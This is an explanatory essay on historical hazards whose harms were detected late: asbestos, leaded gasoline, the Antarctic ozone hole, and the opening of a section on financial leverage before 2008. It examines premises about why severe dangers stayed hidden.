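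Companies withheld some of the evidence too. Leroy Gardner, who directed the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, exposed animals to asbestos for industrial sponsors and recorded cancers in mice. Schepers (1995), who had studied the experimental data, recalls that Gardner did not have the sponsors' permission to publish. After Gardner died, a colleague published a shortened version of the work in 1951 that copied his descriptions almost word for word but left out the mouse cancers. In Britain, Doll published the 1955 results against the wishes of Turner & Newall, which owned the factory.

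Suppression cannot explain the whole delay, because much of the evidence was public. In March 1955 a member of Parliament asked for a special inquiry into lung cancer among men who had worked with asbestos for more than 20 years. The government replied that an inquiry was unnecessary because officials already investigated individual deaths (Hansard, 1955). People also did not always act on risks they recognized. Philip Drinker, a health adviser to the US wartime shipbuilding program, wrote that "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime".

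### Whether severity hid the signs

Merewether and Price found that heavier exposure to asbestos dust produced more cases of asbestosis, and produced them sooner, so greater severity did not weaken the signs. After 10 to 14 years, about 7% of spinners, who did some of the least dusty work, had asbestosis, against 49% of people in dustier jobs. In very dusty work the scarring could develop fully in 7 to 9 years, while at lower concentrations it might take 15 to 25.

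The insulators that Selikoff and colleagues studied had lighter exposure, and twelve of them died of asbestosis, on average 46 years after first contact with the dust. That average exaggerates the difference from more heavily exposed workers, because the study excluded any insulator who died of the disease before 1943. Even so, a higher dose clearly shortens the latency of asbestosis.

It is less clear whether the same is true of the cancers. Neither Wagner nor Selikoff compared latency at different doses in these early studies. A heavier dose could make the first cases appear earlier without shortening latency, because it causes more cancers. Suppose one asbestos cancer in fifty appears within 15 years. A factory that will eventually have 200 cases would have about four by then, while one that will have ten would probably have none.

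Light exposure was much harder to notice. Insulators worked alongside electricians, plumbers and carpenters, and as Selikoff and colleagues put it, "floating fibers do not respect job classifications". People with no connection to the trade could also breathe asbestos. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe a London surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a hospital. If risk is proportional to dose, 100,000 people who each breathe a hundredth of a factory worker's dose will suffer ten times as many cancers as 100 factory workers. But the cases would be scattered across many towns and occupations, and doctors would have little reason to ask about asbestos.

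It was also easier to connect asbestos with a rare disease than with a common one. Four mesotheliomas among 255 deaths stood out because the tumor is rare. Lung cancer is common and most patients have smoked, so a doctor who sees one case will usually blame tobacco. Klebe and colleagues write that asbestos causes more lung cancer than mesothelioma, but that people overlook its role in lung cancer because of smoking.

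Premise 1, that the worst hazards were the least visible until late, is therefore only partly true of asbestos. The cancers became clear decades after asbestosis, and the light exposure that put the most people at risk was the last to attract attention. But by 1930 the British government knew that asbestos was disabling and killing workers. Reducing dust, the remedy for asbestosis, would also have prevented many of the cancers, though nobody had yet proved that asbestos caused them. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed".

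The asbestos case supports Premise 2 less well if the premise means that severity itself hid the signs. Severity did so only in that early deaths from asbestosis concealed cancers that would have appeared later, and those deaths were themselves a warning about the dust. Long latency was the main reason the harm stayed hidden, and it allowed exposure to continue. Widespread use is a better example of something that made the harm both more severe and harder to detect, since it increased the number of victims and made it harder to connect them with asbestos.

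### Deaths and bans

World use of asbestos rose fivefold in the 30 years before Selikoff's 1964 study. Because asbestos diseases take about 30 years to appear, the deaths visible in 1964 reflected roughly a fifth of the exposure at that time. Much of the later harm was still preventable. Kazan-Allen, in *The Precautionary Principle*, cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims, though it would have come too late for the other 18,600.

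Britain decided to ban chrysotile, or white asbestos, in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, and the European Union followed in 1999. At the time, the European Environment Agency reported that asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain and was forecast to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that exposure at work still causes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide.

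The United States acted later, in March 2024, when the Environmental Protection Agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to replace it. In June 2025 the agency told a federal court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan in July. Under the 2024 timetable, the phase-out continues into the mid-2030s.

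## Leaded gasoline: when everyone is exposed, nobody is left to compare

Researchers traced asbestos disease by comparing insulators and miners with people in other jobs. Lead from car exhaust reached almost everyone, so researchers had no comparable unexposed group. The effects of low doses are also easy to mistake for ordinary differences between people, because some children do poorly at school and many adults have heart disease for other reasons.

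### Why oil companies added lead, and what it does

An engine knocks when its fuel ignites too early, which wastes power and limits how far designers can compress the fuel. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking. A penny's worth treated a gallon (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*). Blending in 10% to 20% ethyl alcohol worked equally well, and two dozen other countries used such blends, but GM expected to make more money from lead. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, and the next year GM and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it.

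Burning leaded gasoline releases lead as a fine dust, which people breathe in or swallow after it settles on soil and crops. Lead is chemically similar to calcium, so the body stores it in bones and teeth. It also disrupts signals between nerve cells, and does the most damage while a child's brain is developing. High doses cause convulsions, coma and death. Lower doses produce no obvious symptoms but still harm children. Needleman and Gee list weaker reasoning, a shorter attention span and disruptive behavior among the effects, most of them permanent, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In adults, lead raises blood pressure and contributes to heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, concludes that no level of lead is safe.

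### The poisonings of 1924 and the warnings of 1925

The danger to factory workers was obvious. In October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week, and more than 30 others fell seriously ill. Workers called one DuPont plant the "house of butterflies" because so many of them saw imaginary insects there. Men had already died at that plant and at GM's laboratory in Ohio, but according to Kovarik, nobody outside the companies had connected those deaths. The Bayway poisonings made the front pages at once, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel.

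Bayway was a warning, but it did not directly show what would happen to the public, because the workers had breathed concentrated vapor and people in the street would breathe small amounts of lead dust. Ethyl's defenders relied on this difference. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that seemed to show no risk from exhaust. GM had paid for the work and controlled its release. Critics pointed out that the bureau had tested few animals for a short time and ventilated the cages so well that lead dust could not build up.

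Scientists had warned GM about the public risk before Bayway. In 1922 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, asked the company whether it had considered that tiny daily doses could poison people. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that GM had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

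Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, made a more accurate forecast. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his April 1925 speech, in which he predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, he added at the Surgeon General's conference on the fuel the following month that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognize poisoning from inhaled lead, because its symptoms differ from those of swallowed lead.

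Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, told the conference that a factory could control its conditions, but asked, "how can you control the whole country?" Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, objected to judging the hazard by deaths alone, since lead could disable people without killing them. But Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of public use should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, and had privately told the Public Health Service of concerns about the fuel a week earlier.

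Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and studied 252 people, mainly garage workers, drivers and factory workers. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

Its estimate of the public's exposure was far too low. It relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, although an engine in regular use cannot keep accumulating lead at that rate. One member estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic meter of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms, roughly 70 times as much, partly because traffic had grown.

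The committee knew that its study was small and short. It warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". But the Public Health Service never did the long-term studies the committee asked for. Needleman and Gee write that Ethyl and GM conducted and funded all the research on the additive for the next 40 years.

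### How contamination became the baseline

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, led much of that research. He first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same plant, and found lead in the excreta of both groups. He treated the second group as unexposed and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore not very harmful. Critics at the 1925 conference replied that everyone in the plant might be breathing the fumes.

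Kehoe accepted the criticism and looked for a better control group. He chose a remote farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too, in the villagers' bodies, food and utensils. He took this as confirmation that lead in the body was natural, and liked to say that it "went back to Adam". But people have used lead in pottery glazes for centuries, so the villagers could have been exposed even without cars or factories nearby.

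Kehoe used this research to develop a theory that dominated the field until the 1960s. According to this theory, the body naturally absorbs lead and can cope with it, lead is harmless below a threshold, and the public was well below that threshold. Kehoe set the threshold at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor could notice symptoms. This made the theory hard to disprove, because anyone below the threshold counted as healthy and the lead in healthy people counted as natural.

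The challenge came from a geochemist, Clair Patterson, who was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. The measurements kept going wrong because lead from the air, clothing and even Patterson's own hair got into the samples. Patterson developed strict methods to keep it out, and realized that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level.

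In 1965 Patterson proposed calling the lead levels found in modern people "typical" and keeping "natural" for the levels before human pollution. According to Caltech's *LEAD*, a summary of the work from that year, average blood contained 0.25 parts per million of lead, or about 25 µg/dL. This was reassuring by Kehoe's standard, at well under half the threshold for adults, but Patterson estimated it was about 100 times the natural level.

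Patterson had not measured lead in uncontaminated people, because none could be found. He made the estimate by comparing lead with chemically similar metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their surroundings. Better evidence came from isotopes, forms of lead that differ slightly in mass and occur in different proportions in different ores. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on an isolated mountainside had the same isotope mix, which differed from that of lead that had settled on the ocean floor in prehistoric times. Measurements of Greenland ice layers later confirmed that lead pollution had risen sharply since the industrial revolution.

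Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it in public. Also in 1965, the Public Health Service was still using the old baseline when it reported that blood lead in three American cities was within the accepted range for humans. Researchers had derived that range from people who were already exposed to lead.

### Why ordinary studies could not find the harm

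Epidemiologists usually look for a cause of disease by comparing sick people with healthy people, or exposed people with unexposed people. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) explained that both methods fail if everyone has the same exposure, because they then pick out only what makes some people more susceptible than others. In Rose's example of a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease, because only inherited differences would separate the people who got it from those who did not.

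Lead exposure was not perfectly uniform, but a small difference between two exposed groups is almost as unhelpful as no difference. Suppose that each µg/dL of blood lead lowers a child's IQ by half a point, and that children with no lead would average 100.

| Group | Blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Quiet suburb | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Busy road | 22 | 11 | 89 |

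A researcher who compares 100 children from the busy road with 100 controls from the suburb is looking for a one-point gap in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of about 15, so the standard error of the gap is 15 × √(2/100), or about 2.1 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least two points in either direction about a third of the time. The researcher will probably report that traffic has no effect, although every child in the study has lost at least ten points.

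A larger study could detect the one-point gap, but the number of children needed rises with the inverse square of the difference. An 80% chance of detecting one point at the usual 5% significance level requires about 3,500 children in each group. If the study could compare children on the busy road with children who had no lead exposure, the gap would be 11 points and about 30 in each group would be enough. Without that comparison, even the larger study would put the loss from traffic at one point, when the true loss is 11. National averages would not reveal the loss either, because test publishers periodically reset the scale so that the average child scores 100.

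A study near a large smelter in the 1970s had a similar problem. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* compared children whose blood lead averaged 48 µg/dL with controls who averaged 27. The more exposed children did worse on the nonverbal part of the IQ test, scoring 95 against 103, but the groups did not differ clearly in overall IQ or behavior. The controls had more than five times the level that researchers now associate with damage. Needleman and Gee report that later work suggests the first few micrograms cause most of the harm, so a comparison between 27 and 48 would miss much of it.

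Better controls were hard to find anywhere in the country. *National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) found that only 22% of Americans had blood lead levels below 10 µg/dL in the late 1970s, when sales of leaded gasoline were already falling.

### How researchers measured it

Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician, partly solved the problem by comparing the children with the most and least lead in their bodies. Blood tests show only recent exposure, so Needleman's team collected baby teeth, which store lead from earlier years. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the team recruited first and second graders in two Massachusetts towns, and teachers checked and collected the teeth.

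*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) reported detailed tests of 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group did significantly worse on IQ, language processing and attention, and none of 39 other variables explained the difference. Teachers also rated the classroom behavior of 2,146 children, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning, and problems were more common at higher lead levels.

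The IQ gap was about five points, which the lead industry dismissed as small. It might be small for one child, but a five-point fall in the average has large effects at the extremes. With a standard deviation of 15, the share of children scoring below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share scoring above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

The study could not show where the lead came from. Old paint was another major source, and children in poor housing were more likely to swallow it, so poverty could still account for some of the gap. Later research in New Zealand dealt with this better because traffic there passed through rich and poor neighborhoods alike, as Neuroscience News' *Lead Exposure in Childhood Linked to Lower IQ and Lower Status* explains. Children with more lead still grew up to have lower IQs.

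Evidence about the source came when leaded fuel began to disappear. This was partly due to health regulation, but carmakers also needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust. For the first time in decades, researchers could compare the same population before and after its exposure fell.

A national health survey that happened to be running measured blood lead in 9,832 people between 1976 and 1980, according to Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994). In a preliminary analysis, the CDC found that the average fell from 15.8 to 10.0 µg/dL in four years, a drop of 37%, while the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by half. Blood lead fell in both sexes and in every race and age group. The survey team found that changes in the season, the places sampled or the laboratory's accuracy could not explain the decline.

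Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, notes that researchers have traditionally distrusted comparisons between whole populations, because the people who fall ill may not be the ones who were exposed. The survey largely avoided this objection by measuring lead in each person's blood. Gasoline's share of that lead is less certain. If blood lead fell in proportion to gasoline lead and nothing else changed, gasoline would have supplied about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood. An isotope experiment in Turin, described in LEAD Action News, suggested only about 30%. The estimates may differ because Americans were more exposed to traffic, or because other sources of lead declined at the same time.

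Estimates of the total damage are very large but rest on many assumptions. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates the worldwide benefits of ending leaded gasoline at $2.4 trillion a year, with 1.2 million fewer premature deaths. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, ranks leaded gasoline as by far the most harmful of three major episodes of lead exposure, ahead of those in ancient Rome and early modern Europe. It reports that the fuel, at its peak, raised the lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

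### Whether a test could have revealed the problem

Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that nobody could have seen the problem by testing leaded gasoline in a laboratory. That is true of the tests people actually ran. An engine test shows only whether the engine knocks, and the 1926 committee looked for harm in 252 people and found no clear case of lead poisoning.

But people could suspect the chronic hazard without running the fuel for decades, though they had not measured it. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Henderson predicted both the harm and the failure to notice it. By 1943 a doctor had also found lasting behavior problems in children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning.

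Measuring the harm need not have taken decades either. Needleman's subjects were about six to eight years old, so lead's damage to children appears much sooner than cancer from asbestos. In principle, researchers around 1930 could have tested children in towns with and without leaded fuel. They might well have found nothing, since there were fewer cars, lead paint was common, and laboratories could not routinely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s. But they could at least have stored baby teeth from before 1923, which would have given later researchers a less contaminated baseline.

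Leaded gasoline is therefore a poor example of a hazard that nobody could foresee, but it supports premise 2 better than asbestos does, because wider use both increased the total harm and removed the comparison group. Losing the comparison group hid the harm only because the damage to each person was small and hard to recognize without one. At Bayway, where the dose was high enough to cause convulsions, the danger was obvious within days.

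## The ozone hole: a danger the models did not predict

Unlike researchers who studied lead, those who studied the ozone layer had a clean baseline, because British scientists began measuring ozone over Antarctica in the 1950s, before CFCs had done noticeable damage. They also had an early warning in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone, although nobody had yet measured a loss. Even so, the damage discovered a decade later was far larger than scientists had expected, and it appeared where few of them were looking.

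### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. It makes up about three parts in ten million of the atmosphere. About 90% of the ozone lies between 10 and 50 kilometers up, where it absorbs the sun's most damaging ultraviolet light.

*Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995) traces the discovery to the question of where CFCs go after people release them. James Lovelock, a British scientist with an extremely sensitive gas detector, had found CFC-11 in every air sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica. CFC-11 is a common CFC with no known natural source. The atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made, so apparently almost nothing was removing it.

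Molina and Rowland went through the ways in which gases usually leave the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up colored gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidation destroys almost anything with a bond between carbon and hydrogen. None of these works on CFCs. The molecules drift around until some of them rise to 25 or 30 kilometers, above much of the ozone, where harsher ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

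- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom that could have formed another one, and frees the chlorine to repeat the cycle. By Rowland's figures, each chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules, and companies were releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Two other researchers, Stolarski and Cicerone, had described the same cycle in 1973, but they were interested in volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle.

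Only a tiny fraction of CFC molecules is high enough in the atmosphere to break up at any one time, so the process takes decades. Molina and Rowland calculated an average lifetime of 40 to 55 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12, another common type. By 1995 scientists could compare the amounts released with the amounts still in the air, and their best estimates were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12.

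These lifetimes determine how slowly the gases build up and how long they last. If companies release a gas with an average lifetime of τ years at a constant rate, then after *t* years the air contains a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the amount it will eventually hold. For CFC-11, this is 18% after ten years. Once the releases stop, half of the gas remains after τ × ln 2 years, or 35 years for CFC-11 and 71 for CFC-12. People could therefore make decades of ozone loss unavoidable before the loss was large enough to measure.

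In 1975 two other groups tested part of the theory by sending containers up on balloons to collect air from the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. The amount of CFC-11 fell with height as Molina and Rowland had calculated, which showed that the gas reached the stratosphere and broke up there. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

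The stability of CFCs made them dangerous, but it also made them look safe. They react with almost nothing near the ground, so they are not very poisonous and do not catch fire, and an ordinary safety test in a kitchen or factory would have found little wrong. The same stability lets them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. Premise 2 requires a shared cause like this one, which made the hazard both worse and harder to see. But stability also helped scientists find the problem, since Lovelock could detect CFC-11 in the middle of the ocean only because nothing had removed it.

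### What the models left out

Scientists measure the ozone above a place in Dobson units. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a pure layer one millimeter thick at ground level. The global average is about 300.

Before 1985, scientists expected CFCs to reduce this average by only about 1% per decade, or three Dobson units. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that researchers expected to see the effect first at a height of about 40 kilometers, where ozone has little natural variation. There is not much ozone at that height, so the total would barely change. Natural variation in the total and instrument drift would hide such a small decline for a decade or longer.

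The US National Research Council lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss in successive reports between 1979 and 1984, as laboratories improved their measurements of the reactions in the models. But those measurements could not show whether the models were missing other reactions.

The models covered reactions between gases. In most of the stratosphere, the majority of the chlorine is locked up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). They react with each other very slowly as gases, but much faster on the surface of ice or acid particles. Antarctica provides those surfaces in the following way:

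1. In winter, strong winds circle the continent and isolate the air inside, a pattern called the polar vortex. The air becomes so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere.
2. On the cloud particles, HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine leaves its two safe compounds and builds up as chlorine gas (Cl₂) during the dark months.
3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO.
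4. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, so the second reaction in Molina and Rowland's cycle would be slow. But when ClO is plentiful, two ClO molecules join together, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees both chlorine atoms to attack again.

The loss grows faster than the amount of chlorine because the last step requires two ClO molecules to meet, so doubling the ClO makes pairs form four times as fast. The loss begins soon after the polar night ends and continues rapidly for six or seven weeks. It is local because few places are cold enough for the clouds to form and the vortex keeps ozone-rich air out.

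At Halley Bay, a British research station on the Antarctic coast, October ozone averaged 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s but less than 200 in 1984. It had fallen by at least a third, mostly within a decade. The 1% forecast was a global average, so it is not directly comparable, but the models had not predicted a loss this large anywhere.

Even after the discovery, scientists disagreed about the cause. Some thought ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and research flights over Antarctica in 1987 showed definitively that chlorine was responsible. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) gives a short account of this dispute.

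### How scientists found the hole

The station at Halley Bay was set up for an international research program in 1957 and 1958, when nobody was worried about CFCs. Its instrument compared two wavelengths of ultraviolet light at the ground, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. Gordon Dobson, who had designed the instrument in the 1920s, expected ozone to peak in early spring, as it did over the Norwegian Arctic. At Halley Bay, it stayed level until the middle of spring and rose sharply in November. Dobson correctly concluded that the winter winds were keeping ozone-rich air away.

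The same pattern returned every year until the early 1970s, and this record was the baseline that later scientists needed. A single low reading meant little, since satellites had measured values of about 200 over Antarctica as early as 1970. Scientists could only show that October ozone was falling from year to year with a long series of readings.

Several groups noticed something odd before anyone published a full account. Balloons from Japan's Syowa station measured unusually low ozone in 1982, and Shigeru Chubachi reported the results at a conference in 1984. The results covered only about a year and attracted little notice.

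On October 10, 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey wrote to NASA's center at Wallops Island about ozone readings of around 200 at Halley Bay. He asked whether satellite data could confirm them, and wondered if the eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón the year before had caused them. But the staff at Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, and a different NASA center, Goddard in Maryland, managed the satellite instruments. Someone at Wallops forwarded the letter to a colleague who measured ozone there. Bhartia and McPeters, who both work at Goddard, know of no record of that colleague contacting anyone at their center.

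Goddard could not have confirmed the readings that year anyway. Its computers were slow and it had no digital link to bring in the data, so processing ran about nine months behind. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team did not process the measurements from October 1983 until June 1984. (Schmidt gives August.)

Goddard's program converted the satellite's ultraviolet readings into ozone totals using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles' totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The program could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them as doubtful. Schmidt puts the lower cutoff at 180. The program flagged many readings over Antarctica in the data for September and October 1983.

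The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its intended lifetime of one year, but soon ruled that out. It then compared the satellite's readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, normally a trusted check. The station had reported ordinary ozone levels, about twice as high as the satellite's. The station's figures were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and the South Pole group withdrew the figures in 1986. The data from Halley Bay would have supported the satellite's readings, but they had not gone to the international data center whose published tables NASA was using.

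The South Pole's measurements from October 1984 finally agreed with the satellite's. That December the Goddard team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in Prague in August 1985. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published the Halley Bay record in *Nature* and suggested that CFCs were responsible. NASA's maps then showed that the loss extended across the continent.

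NASA's program flagged the low readings without deleting them, and Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours. They are defending their own group, but the summary from December 1984 supports them. In a popular version of this story, the computer threw the readings away and scientists recovered them only after Farman's paper. Schmidt, who had often repeated that version, now blames poor communication between research groups.

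Farman was less forgiving. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he recalled that the program had flagged about 70% of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". But he also said that NASA knew about the low values before the *Nature* paper came out. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether NASA should have noticed them sooner.

The *Nature* paper appeared nineteen months after Shanklin's letter, a short delay compared with the lifetimes of CFCs. Schmidt expects that one of the other groups would soon have reported the loss if Farman had not. The incomplete models probably mattered more than this delay, because they gave scientists little reason to watch Antarctica during the decade after Molina and Rowland's warning.

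### Whether greater severity would have hidden the danger

Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he said that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, severe ozone loss could have arrived before chemists knew enough to explain it. He concluded that humanity had been lucky.

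Atom for atom, bromine destroys many times more ozone than chlorine. Sunlight quickly frees it from the compounds that would otherwise keep it inactive, so it can do serious damage without polar clouds. Bromine could therefore have caused severe ozone loss over populated regions and at any time of year.

If ozone had collapsed in the mid-1960s, scientists would have noticed the loss sooner than a small decline, because ground stations in several parts of the world were already measuring ozone by the late 1950s. Explaining it would have been harder. In 1974 Molina and Rowland could draw on Lovelock's measurements and on laboratory data about how chlorine reacts. Chemists in the mid-1960s would have had to discover much of this during the emergency, while other scientists looked for an explanation in the weather or the sun.

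The formula for slack helps separate detection from explanation. Suppose serious harm becomes unavoidable ten years after ozone readings first drop, and industry needs six years to replace the chemicals. If chemists already have a theory and take two years to confirm it, there are two years to spare. If they start with no theory and take eight years to find and confirm one, the response comes four years too late, even though the drop was equally visible in both cases. A more severe hazard would shorten the initial ten years.

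Crutzen's example therefore supports premise 4, that late signs leave too little time to respond, more than it supports premise 2. A more severe danger would have left less time to understand it, but would not have been less visible. Chemists might also have found the answer faster than Crutzen feared. Detectors like Lovelock's pick up bromine compounds as well as CFCs, and a worldwide loss would have drawn far more scientists to the problem. After the Antarctic hole was discovered, scientists settled its main cause in only about two years, though they had a decade of work on chlorine to build on.

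In one respect, the severity of the ozone loss did weaken the evidence for it. If ozone over Antarctica had fallen from 320 to 220 Dobson units, Goddard's program would have treated the result as normal data. A fall to 150 was outside its range, so the program marked the reading as doubtful. The effect was small, but it could happen with any instrument whose designers assume that extreme values are errors. However, the sudden increase in flagged readings was itself a warning sign, and the team investigated it. The false reading from the South Pole then delayed confirmation for several months.

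Premise 1 holds only in part for the ozone layer. Specialists knew about the hazard before anyone had measured any harm, unlike with asbestos. But they did not foresee where the worst loss would occur or how large it would be.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 international assessment, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) summarizes in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment, the 2026 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, is due at the end of the year.

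The hole still varies greatly with the weather. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst that year, Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010.

The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) reports that it covered an average of 25 million square kilometers during the peak season, more than twice the area of the United States. On September 18 it reached 27.1 million square kilometers, about 90% of the record set in 2000. NOAA attributes the size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometers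 larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

Someone who saw only the last two years of data might conclude that the ozone layer was getting worse. Distinguishing a trend from a year of unusual weather takes a long record, as it did at Halley Bay.

A reassuring assumption about emissions has also turned out to be wrong. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs, does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), this exemption was based on the assumptions that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline. They project that about 3.6% will escape between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and the tropics by 6 to 11 years, according to a summary by the International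 Institute of Refrigeration, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

The network of ground stations that tracks the ozone layer is shrinking, Arete News reports in *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Scientists also need stations that measure the chemicals themselves, particularly in the Global South, which has large gaps. In November 2026 the treaty's member countries discussed building more of these stations, but the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that they could not agree on how host countries would operate them and adopted no decision.

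## Financial risk before 2008: calm markets that encouraged more borrowing

Unlike ozone levels, financial risk can change when a measurement of it is published, because banks and investors use such measurements to decide how much to borrow. Before 2008, reassuring measurements may have added to the danger by encouraging more borrowing.

The crisis began with American mortgages. House prices had risen for years while lenders made more loans to risky borrowers. When prices fell, many borrowers defaulted, and the losses reached banks around the world that had little money of their own to absorb them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, lending froze, and most rich countries fell into recession.

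### Leverage, volatility and value at risk

Leverage is the ratio of what a bank or household owns to its equity, the part it would keep after repaying its debts. A family that buys a $500,000 house with $50,000 of savings and a $450,000 loan has a leverage of 10. If the price of the house falls by 10%, the family loses all its equity. At a leverage of 40, a 2.5% fall would have the same effect.

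Volatility is how much a price varies. Economists usually measure it as the standard deviation of the price's percentage changes over a day, a month or a year.

Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. If price changes follow a bell curve, losses of more than 2.33 standard deviations happen 1% of the time, so the value at risk is 2.33 × volatility × assets. For a bank with $100 million of assets and a daily volatility of 1%, it is $2.33 million. This figure does not measure how much the bank might lose on the hundredth day. Banks also tend to estimate volatility from recent prices, so a few quiet years will lower the figure even if nothing else has changed.

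### How safe the system looked

The best-known measure of expected volatility is the VIX, an index that the Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates from the prices investors pay to insure against swings in American stocks. In January 2007 it fell below 10, about half its long-run average. A reading of 10 means investors expect a standard deviation of 10% a year, or about 3% a month. In November 2008 the VIX passed 80, or about 23% a month.

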